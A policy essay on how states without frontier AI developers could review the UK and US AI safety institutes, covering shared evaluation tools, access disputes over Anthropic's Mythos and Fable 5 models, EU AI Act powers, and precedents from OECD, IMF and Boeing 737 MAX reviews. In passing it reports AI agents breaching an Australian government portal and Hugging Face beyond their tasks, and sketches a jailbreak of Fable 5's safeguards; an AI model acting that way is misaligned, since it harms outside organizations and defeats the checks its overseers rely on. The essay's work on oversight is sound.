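Competent reviewers may still overlook the same things as the institute they review. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the UK institute gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use, including the one in the United States. They add that Britain often helped set up similar bodies abroad. The hacking part of the 2025 agent test relied on Inspect, a British statistical package called HiBayES, and the US center's version of Cybench. A reviewer who learned the work from these tools might accept their assumptions without noticing.

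Some of the danger lies in the software. If a puzzle names the wrong file, every team that uses the same copy will get the same low score, and their agreement will look like confirmation. But faults like this are fairly easy to find once someone looks, because anyone can read the code.

Shared habits are harder to detect. The 2024 pilot exposed a problem with the British approach to the reading-comprehension test because the three teams' scores differed. If all three had followed that approach, they would probably have agreed on a score in the low seventies, and nobody would have had a reason to suspect that the model could do better.

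Since then the Network has deliberately reduced such disagreement. Members agreed on common instructions before they began the cyber tests in the second exercise, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with saving time. This was a sensible way to produce comparable results, but it would be a drawback in a review, because reviewers who repeat a test in exactly the same way learn only whether the institute followed its own procedure.

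The objection therefore supports using varied methods more strongly than it counts against non-host reviewers. American and British staff use the same tools, so having them review each other would not solve the problem. Among the non-host institutes, Singapore's ran its parts of the exercises on its own toolkit, Moonshot, and the French team has questioned a grading method it did not design. A review could require at least one team member to repeat a sample of tests with different software and newly written instructions.

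Agreed standards can also have blind spots. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's points of consensus say that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, describe their efforts to draw out the model's best performance, and include estimates of uncertainty. But the institutes under review helped write these criteria, and an evaluation could meet all of them and still ignore the most important risk.

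### Lawyers, auditors and regulators

Checking for conflicts of interest is work for lawyers, auditors and regulators, and shared software does not hinder it. Many states without frontier developers have these professionals. Canada, France and Kenya all have national audit institutions, whose staff are used to examining public bodies that do not welcome it. Financial supervisors and competition authorities also have long experience overseeing firms that know more than they do.

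The closest comparative evidence only partly supports the idea that non-host states could supply auditors more easily than model testers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical evaluation, which fits the idea. However, most were also weaker in verification, compliance and accountability, which are close to what an audit of independence requires. The study measured arrangements for governing AI, so a country could score poorly and still have excellent public auditors, though they would need time to learn how model testing works.

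Auditors would also need technical colleagues. If an auditor discovers that an institute dropped a test two days after a call with the developer, the records may show who decided to drop it and what reason they gave, such as a faulty test environment. That explanation could well be true, because environments often are faulty, as the 2025 agent test showed. Only someone who can read the transcripts could tell whether the fault was serious enough to justify dropping the test.

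## Whether reviewers can get access to models and records

A reviewer has to read a test's transcripts to judge whether an institute had good reason to drop the test. The institute keeps the transcripts in its own files, along with its emails, drafts and agreements, but the model that produced the transcripts usually runs on the developer's servers. Reviewers would therefore have to ask the institute for the records and the developer for the model, and either could refuse.

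### Who can refuse

A developer controls its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can refuse access to them unless a law requires it. Its government can also stop it from granting access, by restricting exports or by asking it to refuse. The institute has less say because it uses the model with the developer's permission. It can refuse to rerun a test for reviewers, but it normally cannot let them use the model themselves.

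The institute and its parent ministry hold the records and could open most of them to reviewers without asking the developer for anything new. The developer can object that the files contain trade secrets, or hint that it will share less next time. It may also have a contractual right to be consulted, though outsiders cannot check this where the agreements are unpublished. The host government can refuse access to the model or the records, for example on national security grounds.

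Openly released models are an exception. Reviewers could download one of the DeepSeek models that the US center has evaluated and repeat the center's tests, as far as its published description of them allows.

### Thurnherr's scheme for sharing information

Thurnherr appears to offer the only published scheme for deciding which of the British and American institutes' information other institutes should see. It begins by asking whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, build capacity or foster consensus. If so, two more questions follow: does the information include sensitive proprietary material, and could a leak advance AI capabilities or endanger national security? If the answer to both is clearly no, the institute should share the information. If the answer to either is clearly yes, it should hold the information back, and if there is doubt it should decide case by case.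 This produces three tiers:

- "No Brainers" include lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, and software such as Inspect.
- The "Gray Area" covers preliminary research, risk estimates, detailed evaluation methods, and evaluation results for models that are already public.
- "High Trust" information includes evaluation results for unreleased models, access to those models, proprietary material such as weights and training data, and reports of cyber incidents at developers. An institute might share some of this with a trusted ally, but not with the whole Network.

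Most of the information a review needs is in the upper two tiers. Reviewers following up a worrying finding would want the test results, which are High Trust before the model's release and in the Gray Area afterwards. They would also want the detailed methods, which are in the Gray Area, to see whether the testers had tried hard enough. The lowest tier includes the institute's standards and software. Reviewers could use these to judge the institute's work, but they describe how staff are supposed to work, not what they did in a particular test.

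Thurnherr does not assign a tier to agreements with developers, correspondence or conflict-of-interest declarations, but the scheme's questions suggest where they would go. Agreements and emails probably contain some proprietary information, so an institute would withhold them or decide case by case. Declarations of shareholdings and past employers contain no trade secrets and would be of little use to an attacker, so an institute could share them under the scheme. Its staff might object on privacy grounds.

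The scheme may be stricter than a review requires. Thurnherr designed it for routine sharing with a network of governments, where every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Half a dozen named reviewers reading files in one building would pose a smaller risk. Reviewers can also wait until a developer has released a model, when Thurnherr's objections to sharing the test results are weaker. A review of how an institute handled those results is still worth doing six months later.

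### Access disputes in 2026

The 2026 disputes over access to models are the best evidence of how a host government treats foreign officials who ask for access, though they did not concern institutes' records. The disputes began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security weaknesses. The company limited the preview to about 200 organizations under its Project Glasswing program. The UK institute had access, but the European Union did not.

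The EU had little legal leverage at that point. According to The Decoder, Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market. However, EU guidelines treat a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market in some cases, such as when that use is essential to a service offered in the EU. The European Commission said it was examining the legal position.

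*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by May 11 the European Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to the model and had met Anthropic four or five times. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to its latest model, according to *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (Agence Europe, 2026). Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic might be choosing only the best outside testers, and contrasted the UK institute's "proven track record" with the still unproven EU AI Office. A newly formed review team would also lack a track record.

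Anthropic's consent might not have been enough, because EU access would probably also need the US government's approval, according to a person familiar with the Commission's plans cited in Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. On June 1, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides then began to negotiate how ENISA would keep its access secure.

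They had not finished when the US government intervened. On June 9 Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, for trusted partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

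The order made no exception for allies. By its terms, it applied even to the foreign staff of the UK institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by threat, so it shut out a French or British defender of critical infrastructure but not an American criminal. However, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview of Mythos.

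Brussels then made its case to the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (June 25, 2026). On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

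ENISA did not yet have access when the June order was issued, although several news reports said the order had cut it off. On July 1, the Commission said that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). A spokesman did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until September 10, five months after Anthropic's first announcement. ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its September 3 release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

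Two weeks later, on September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and gave as a reason that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its new Mythos 5.1 from the institute, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

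Britain's experience is the more informative of the two because a request was enough to end its institute's early access. Developers wanted to work with the institute, and it has tested more advanced models than any other foreign body is known to have tested. OpenAI had also complied with a request in June to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The October reversal allowed developers to share models with Britain again but gave the institute no right to receive them.

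A review team that needed live access to a new model would be in a weaker position than the UK institute, because it would have less to offer the developer and a rule based on nationality could exclude every member. But delay would harm a review less than it harms safety testing. European defenders could not prepare for Mythos during the five months they went without it. Reviewers, however, could examine a test from the previous year if the developer had kept the version the institute tested.

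### The European Union's legal powers

On August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office gained the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require corrective measures, so it no longer has to rely on invitations. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

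*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office examine a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the documents already obtained are insufficient. The office may also examine a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. In either case, it must first consult a board of member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and may request source code.

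Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The UK institute has to negotiate for such access.

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. In October, Euronews reported that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organizations. Officials had decided that the documents the companies volunteered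 were inadequate, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

It is less clear how well the power to demand a model will work. ENISA got Mythos 5 through negotiation, and the Commission has not said whether the prospect of its new powers influenced Anthropic. A demand under European law would not cancel an American export order, so a company facing both would have to disobey one or withdraw its model from Europe. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that the Fable 5 shutdown had shown how the United States could cut off European access overnight. It wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate cyber capabilities itself. The Commission has announced that it plans to have a European evaluation capacity for cybersecurity operating in 2027.

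### Why these powers stop short of an institute's files

Article 92 of the EU AI Act places duties on providers and their representatives. The UK institute and the US center provide no general-purpose models, so the AI Office cannot order them to produce a transcript or fine them for refusing. The article also lets the office investigate only whether a model is dangerous or its provider has broken the Act, not whether another government's testers were too lenient.

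Developers' records offer a partial way around this. A developer has its own copies of its agreement with an institute, the findings it received and the comments it sent back. The AI Office could ask for these where they bear on the developer's compliance, and the requests that the Commission described in October already covered "external evaluation". The answers might show that a company had pressed an institute to change a report, but they would not include the institute's internal discussion of whether to give way, which a reviewer would most want to read.

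The office would also have trouble passing the documents on. *Article 78*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers under the Act, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A request would be hard to defend if its real aim was to investigate the UK institute.

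Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries, but only where necessary, and only with "regulatory authorities" in countries that have signed an adequate confidentiality arrangement. On a plain reading, the AI Office could not give a developer's confidential documents to the Japanese institute, which is not a regulator, even if Japan had signed such an arrangement. An EU official on a review team with members from Canada, Kenya and Singapore might know relevant facts and be unable to tell the others. The office could still share findings that contain nothing confidential.

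### Four levels of evidence

Reviewers would therefore depend mainly on the host's consent to see an institute's records, and the host could grant different levels of access. The Fable 5 dispute can illustrate what each level would reveal. Anthropic wrote that before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It said none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Three days after the launch, the US government issued its order. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a narrower jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company considered the resulting discoveries minor. Suppose reviewers want to know whether the UK institute had missed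 an important weakness, or had found it and kept quiet.

Reviewers could check little of an institute's work from public documents alone. Anthropic's statement combines the hours of all the testers, so a reader cannot tell how long the UK institute spent. The statement also leaves out what the institute's staff tried and what they told the company. According to Anthropic, even the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Public documents are more useful for finding grounds for suspicion, such as a weakness that a developer's report on a model lists but the institute's report omits.

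Reviewers could learn much more from redacted records, even with every technical detail blacked out. They could see when the institute received the model, when it sent its findings, who replied and what changed in the next draft. They might find that its staff had warned about this type of jailbreak and that the company had answered before launch. But someone has to choose what to black out, and an institute could hide an embarrassing email by marking it as a trade secret. Reviewers couldn't tell this from a legitimate redaction by looking at the page. They would need a list of every withheld passage with a reason for each, and someone outside the institute would have to check a sample against the originals.

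In a supervised reading room, reviewers read the full documents but cannot take copies away. The European Commission's July regulation has rules that could be adapted for this, although they were written to let a company facing a fine examine the evidence. A small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and the Commission may require them to read it on its premises. They must not discuss the contents with anyone who has not signed the terms. They have a week to ask for a version of a document that they may show to the company. The Commission must be told if they join that company or one of its competitors at any time up to three years after the investigation ends.

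A review could adopt nearly all of these rules, including the chance to challenge a redaction after reading the redacted text. The exception is the regulation's rule that keeps the Commission's own internal documents and correspondence out of the file. That rule makes sense when a company is under investigation, but reviewers of an institute would need the institute's equivalent papers. A host state can open sensitive records to foreigners, as the United States did for the aviation regulators who examined its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

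Technical reviewers who had the transcripts could see whether the UK institute's staff had tried anything like the disputed jailbreak on Fable 5, and how they had scored the result, without relying on the institute's summary.

Repeating the test on the model would show whether the jailbreak worked and how much harm it could do. Reviewers would need the version that the institute tested, with the same safeguards. The public version might not match it, because it is unclear what technical changes, if any, Anthropic made before Fable 5 returned in July. ENISA's work has the same problem, because neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing, according to The Next Web. Reviewers would not need Anthropic's help to check its claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things without a jailbreak, because GPT-5.5 is available to the public.

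A repeat test can show that an institute's result was wrong but not why. The institute might have missed a weakness because of pressure from the developer, a shortage of time or an honest mistake, and only the records could show which. The table rates how useful each kind of evidence could be for the main parts of a review.

| Part of the review | Public documents | Redacted records | Reading room | Repeating a test |
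|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | That an agreement exists, and sometimes its aims | Main terms and dates of changes | Full terms, including any right to comment on findings | Nothing more |
| Choice of tests | Tests that the institute published | Tests that staff planned and dropped, with dates | The reasons for dropping them | Whether a dropped test would have changed the verdict |
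| Unwelcome results | Very little | Who knew, and when | The finding and the developer's reply | Whether the finding was correct |
| Staff movement | Some senior hires and departures | Declarations of interest without names | Declarations matched to particular tests | Nothing more |
| Publication decisions | Gaps in what the institute publishes | Who decided, and when | The reasons and the unpublished text | Nothing more |

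### How much reviewers can learn without the model

Access to the model adds nothing to three of the five rows, and in the other two a reviewer could find most of what they need to detect capture in the reading room. This is because capture affects decisions, and government decisions usually leave a record in emails, drafts and calendar entries. A team that had to choose should therefore ask for full records first. Records are also easier for the host government to grant, because it can do so without making a developer do anything.

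Records also have gaps, because people can settle delicate matters by telephone. A more serious problem is that they leave out tests that nobody proposed because everyone in the office knew the developer would be annoyed. An experienced evaluator might notice that an obvious test was missing, but would have to run it on the model to find out whether the omission mattered.

Reviewers without access to the model would also struggle to say how much a weak effort had distorted a score. The British team's files from the Network's 2024 pilot would have shown a reviewer that the team's reading-comprehension instructions were basic, but not by how many points this had lowered the score.

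As a compromise, the institute's staff could run a test designed by the reviewers while the reviewers watched. The developer would have to agree, but it would not have to open an account for a foreign government or allow the model to be used outside its existing arrangement with the institute. A rule like the June order might still prevent this, since officials could decide that a foreign national who watches a model's answers appear on a screen has had access to the model. In that case, reviewers could use an older model that the institute had tested and the developer had since released worldwide.

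## Whether states without frontier developers can criticize host states

Reviewers who have read the files and understood the tests still have to publish their findings, and their government has to support them. Its standing to do so depends on legitimacy, which is its right to ask how another country's institute works, and leverage, which is whatever gives the host state a reason to listen. A small state harmed by an American model would have plenty of legitimacy but perhaps no leverage.

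### Harm that crosses borders

The main argument that states without frontier developers can legitimately criticize host states is that a failure in one country can do damage in another. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, which Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, identifies as the Medicare Statistics Portal. The agent ran on an internal model tasked with researching public health spending. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Hall, in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident exposed no personal information. The breaches also affected the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and Victoria's health department, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government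 websites without authorization*.

The Australian government did not know about the breach for twelve weeks. During that time, on July 24, its signals intelligence agency published a notice about another intrusion, in which OpenAI models had accessed the AI platform Hugging Face (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OpenAI discovered the Australian breach in mid-August, while checking its past training and tests because of the Hugging Face incident. It notified Australia on September 10 through a generic public email address. The company later apologized and said it had waited because it wanted to give a full account.

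This gives Australia a clear complaint against OpenAI, but a less direct one against the US center. No public account indicates that either the American or the British institute had tested this model or inspected the network it ran on. But Australia's institute has no comparable relationship with OpenAI, so the Australian government depends largely on the other two to notice when a developer cannot contain its models. Australian reviewers could reasonably ask whether those institutes examine models that companies use only internally and, if not, whether they decided that themselves or a developer objected.

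States also have a claim even if no one has been harmed. If a Canadian health ministry buys a model partly because the UK institute has tested it, the ministry relies on that test as much as a British hospital does.

### Criticism without cost

A state without frontier developers may demand more caution than it would accept if the developers were its own. If reviewers from such states recommended that the US center spend three more months on each model, American developers would lose sales and the American government would worry about Chinese competitors. The reviewers' own countries would lose much less, and their ministers might even gain support at home for being tough on a foreign company.

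Slow launches do have downsides abroad, as European cyber defenders found while they waited for Mythos. The host also has the opposite bias, because a government that would lose an industry has a reason to accept too little caution. These points don't fully answer the objection, which remains a good reason not to let reviewers decide how much risk a host should accept or whether a company should release a model.

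The objection to criticism from states without frontier developers has much less force against a finding that an institute let a developer delete an awkward paragraph. Keeping the paragraph might embarrass the company, but it would not require a new rule or delay a launch. A review confined to agreed criteria would mostly produce findings of this kind. The reviewing states could also submit their own institutes to the same review, which would discourage them from inventing standards they could not meet.

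### Dependence on the United States

A government that has the right to ask questions may still face consequences for asking them. Most of the strongest models are American, as is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run them. The US government can restrict exports of both the models and the chips. Five of the Network's eight non-host members (Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea) also have defense treaties with the United States. When the American export order of June 2026 cut off foreign users, Downing Street asked the White House to exempt Britain and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported.

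The United States has also used trade to change an ally's technology policy. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, a levy on large online companies, many of them American. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, the finance department announced that Canada would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

Criticism of the US center might not provoke the same reaction, because it would take no money from American companies. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute. That case is closer in subject, but officials did not present the request as punishment for anything Britain had said. No government is known to have suffered retaliation for criticizing the US center, perhaps because none has published a serious criticism of it.

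Governments may also stay quiet without being threatened. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist quoted by Hall, expected Australia and OpenAI to settle their differences because Australia wants the company there. Albanese did promise legal consequences, however. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Australia therefore had some leverage over a company that wanted to regain its trust, but this does not mean the American government would open the US center's files to Australian officials.

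Britain has less power over potential critics, although it can stop sharing what its institute knows.

### The European market and joint action

The European Union has more economic leverage than any other non-host member of the Network. Developers want to sell to its roughly 450 million people, and its AI Act gives it legal powers over those that sell there. However, this leverage applies to companies and not to AI safety institutes, which don't sell products.

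The EU could give less weight to tests from an institute that refused a review or did badly in one. It would then ask that state's developers for more evidence of their own, which would give them a commercial reason to want a credible institute at home. The American government might well call this a trade barrier.

Smaller states can protect themselves by acting together. If eight governments adopt a critical report, the host has to retaliate against all of them or pick one more or less arbitrarily. But each of the eight can ask for softer wording, and the government most exposed to retaliation has the strongest reason to do so. This has not always happened in past international reviews.

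### The OECD's review of Britain

In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, over alleged bribery in the Al Yamamah arms deal with Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had reportedly threatened to stop cooperating with Britain on security if the investigation continued. Britain had ratified the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, and Article 5 of the convention prohibits national economic interest or relations with another state from influencing the investigation and prosecution of foreign bribery.

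The convention's members monitor one another through the OECD Working Group on Bribery. In March 2007 the group, which then had 36 member countries, repeated its serious concerns about the dropped case and ordered a further examination of Britain (OECD 2007). Canada supplied a justice ministry lawyer, a foreign ministry legal officer and a police inspector as examiners, and France supplied a treasury official, a Paris judge and a magistrate from an anti-corruption service. The six examiners and four OECD staff spent three days in London in April 2008.

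According to the examination's report, OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), Britain cooperated only partly. It left many of the examiners' 125 written questions unanswered, including some about Al Yamamah. But two campaign groups, one of them Campaign Against Arms Trade, had challenged the decision in the British courts, and the government had released internal letters and minutes during the case, some of them redacted. The High Court found the decision unlawful in April 2008, and the House of Lords overturned that ruling in July, as Campaign Against Arms Trade's *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008) recounts.

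Using these papers, the examiners found that British officials had considered almost no response to the Saudi threats except ending the case. The Serious Fraud Office had never consulted the security services directly. It had relied on the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia, who also appeared to have helped negotiate the sale of Typhoon fighter aircraft to the Saudis. The prime minister acknowledged in a minute to the attorney general that Article 5 ruled out economic considerations, but still stressed the difficulty the investigation was causing for the Typhoon contract.

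Britain had argued that Article 5 bound only the person who made the decision, and that the OECD should not consider what anyone else in government said about the case. The examiners considered the ministers' arguments anyway. But they declined to decide whether national security could ever justify dropping a case under Article 5, and they took no view on whether BAE had paid bribes.

The Working Group adopted the report in October 2008 and said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned". It asked Britain to report in writing on new legislation at each of the group's meetings and reserved the right to send examiners back. It also warned that Britain's weak law might lead business partners and development banks to check British companies more carefully, and recommended that Britain consider reopening the Al Yamamah case if circumstances changed enough. Transparency International's *OECD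 report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) described partner states as "particularly incensed" by the decision to drop the case.

Parliament passed the Bribery Act about eighteen months later, in April 2010. The Act created a separate offense of bribing a foreign official and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery. It also ended the need for the attorney general's consent to prosecute. The Working Group had recommended reform on all three points.

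The group's share of the credit is harder to judge. It had pressed Britain to improve its law since 1999 with little success, and Britain's Law Commission had called the law uncertain and inconsistent in 1998. When the examiners reported, the Law Commission was about to publish its proposals and the government already planned a draft bill. The review probably hastened a reform that had support at home, but it did not get the Al Yamamah investigation reopened.

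The case is still good evidence that foreign officials can criticize a powerful state in detail and in public. Canada's economy was much smaller than Britain's. France could be accused of self-interest, since its manufacturer Dassault makes a rival to the Typhoon, but Britain could hardly dismiss evidence from its own files. Canada had the support of the rest of the Working Group in 2008, whereas it stood alone in 2025, when it gave way to the United States within days. The comparison is imperfect, because Canada depends on the United States far more than it has depended on Britain in recent decades.

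Britain dropped a major criminal investigation when a partner threatened to withdraw security cooperation. A government that relies on American intelligence might worry about the same threat if it reviewed the US center.

### The IMF's deference to large economies

The International Monetary Fund monitors its members' economies and is supposed to warn them of risks. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), its Independent Evaluation Office examined why the Fund had given so little warning of the financial crisis. The office found that between 2004 and 2007 the Fund had largely endorsed the American and British policies and financial practices that it saw as encouraging innovation and growth.

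Staff mostly shared the two governments' belief that their financial systems were sound. They also felt uncomfortable challenging officials who had better access to banking data, knew their own markets and had many highly qualified economists. The evaluators wrote that the Fund was sometimes "in awe of" these officials' reputation and expertise, and suggested this was perhaps "intellectual capture".

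Other reasons had to do with power. Many of the Fund's economists thought their managers would side with a large country's government in a disagreement. Governments had only occasionally asked the Fund to replace members of the teams assessing them, but staff across the organization knew of these cases. In some large economies, though not in the United States, officials openly pressed staff to tone down their criticism, and one staff member described the concluding meetings as negotiations over language.

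IMF staff and managers reported no overt pressure to change their message about the United States. But many staff members believed they could only go so far in criticizing the Fund's largest shareholders, and one explained that "you're owned by these governments". Teams found it easier to be blunt with smaller countries, and those countries noticed the difference. In a survey cited in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *How Did Country Authorities View the IMF’s Performance?*, 86 percent of respondents from large emerging markets said the Fund's monitoring served its largest shareholders. Staff sometimes gave sensitive warnings only in conversation, and some officials who heard them later admitted they could not remember what was said.

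Deference explains only part of the failure. The evaluators did not count political constraints as a major factor, with the possible exception of self-censorship, and put more weight on groupthink and poor analysis. They also denied that missing data was a core reason, because staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had. In their reply, IMF (2011), the Fund's staff complained that the evaluators had underplayed supervisors' resistance to sharing data on globally important institutions. The staff also pointed out that most financial experts outside the Fund had missed the crisis.

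Reviewers of an AI safety institute would know less than its staff about an unreleased model, and the institute would control most of what they could learn about it. If the staff blamed a worrying result on a faulty test environment, the reviewers might accept the explanation out of respect for the staff's greater experience.

The staff replied that the advice to strengthen incentives to "speak truth to power" was valid but exceedingly difficult for any international agency to follow. The reforms they listed included making stability assessments mandatory for the most important financial centers, which had previously been able to decline them.

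### What lets weaker reviewers speak plainly

The IMF had far more economists, money and regular contact with governments than the six examiners who went to London, but the examiners were blunter. Two cases are too few to show why, and one is famous partly because its reviewers were so outspoken. Still, some differences between the cases would matter for a review of an AI safety institute.

The examiners could compare a particular decision with a rule that Britain had accepted. IMF staff had to judge whether a whole financial system was safe, and the host's experts could always claim to know better. Asking why a paragraph disappeared from an institute's report after a call with the developer would be like the examiners' task. Disputing the institute's estimate of what an unreleased model could do would be closer to the IMF's. A team from less powerful states should therefore start with questions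 about conduct, and challenge technical judgments only where it has the transcripts and someone who can interpret them.

The reviewers' employer also matters. The six examiners were officials of Canada and France, and Britain had no say over their careers. IMF staff worked for an organization in which the United States and Britain were major shareholders, and they doubted that their managers would defend them. The British government coordinates the Network, so reviewers employed by a Network secretariat might have similar doubts when assessing the UK institute.

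The Working Group also put its criticism in writing, adopted it jointly and kept asking for progress reports. The subject would come up again at the next meeting, so Britain could not wait for two countries to lose interest. Non-host states could do the same without any new power over the United States or Britain.

Non-host states would find the rule harder to copy because no treaty requires a government to keep its AI safety institute independent of developers. Britain tried to stop the OECD from reviewing its ministers' arguments even though it had ratified the convention. A host that had ratified nothing could object to an entire review on the same grounds. Non-host states would first need the United States and Britain to accept a short written standard, such as one barring developers from changing or delaying an institute's findings except to protect named kinds of sensitive information.

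With such a standard, a group of non-host states could probably criticize the UK institute as plainly as Canada and France criticized the Serious Fraud Office. The evidence about the United States is less encouraging. The OECD case did not involve it, and IMF staff held back from criticizing it even without a request from Washington.

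## How foreign regulators reviewed the US approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2019 the United States let foreign officials criticize one of its agencies in detail. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, asked regulators from eight countries and the European Union to examine how it had approved the plane. This is the closest precedent for a foreign review of the US center, because the reviewers examined a US agency's judgment of an American company's product.

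### Two crashes and a delegated approval

The FAA certified the first version of the MAX in March 2017, as an update of an aircraft it had approved in 1967. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*.

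Both flights involved a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it to improve how the plane handled in certain high-speed turns, and later extended it to low speeds. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the main wings and the oncoming air.

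According to the agency's own account, FAA (2020), MCAS pushed the nose down when that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle. The pilots could counter this with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed again. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

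The FAA had authorized Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. American law allows such delegation, and Congress had encouraged it, as Elias (2021) notes in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. According to the reviewers' own report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the work went on. It first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, then delegated those too.

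### A mixed team

The review began in late April 2019, and the FAA signed its charter on June 1. The chair was Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator. In his *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* (2019), Hart said he had also spent 14 years at the FAA but took no pay from it for the review. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The FAA chose staff who had not worked on the MAX's certification, but they were still employees of the agency under review.

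The nine authorities had very different experience:

- Brazil, Canada, China and the European Union had manufacturers of large passenger aircraft, and regulators who certified their designs.
- Japan was developing a regional jet, and Indonesia built small turboprops.
- Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had no manufacturer of large passenger aircraft.

States without an aircraft industry therefore did not conduct the review alone. The published findings do not record who wrote each part, so we cannot tell whether the Australian, Singaporean and Emirati members could have done it without the others.

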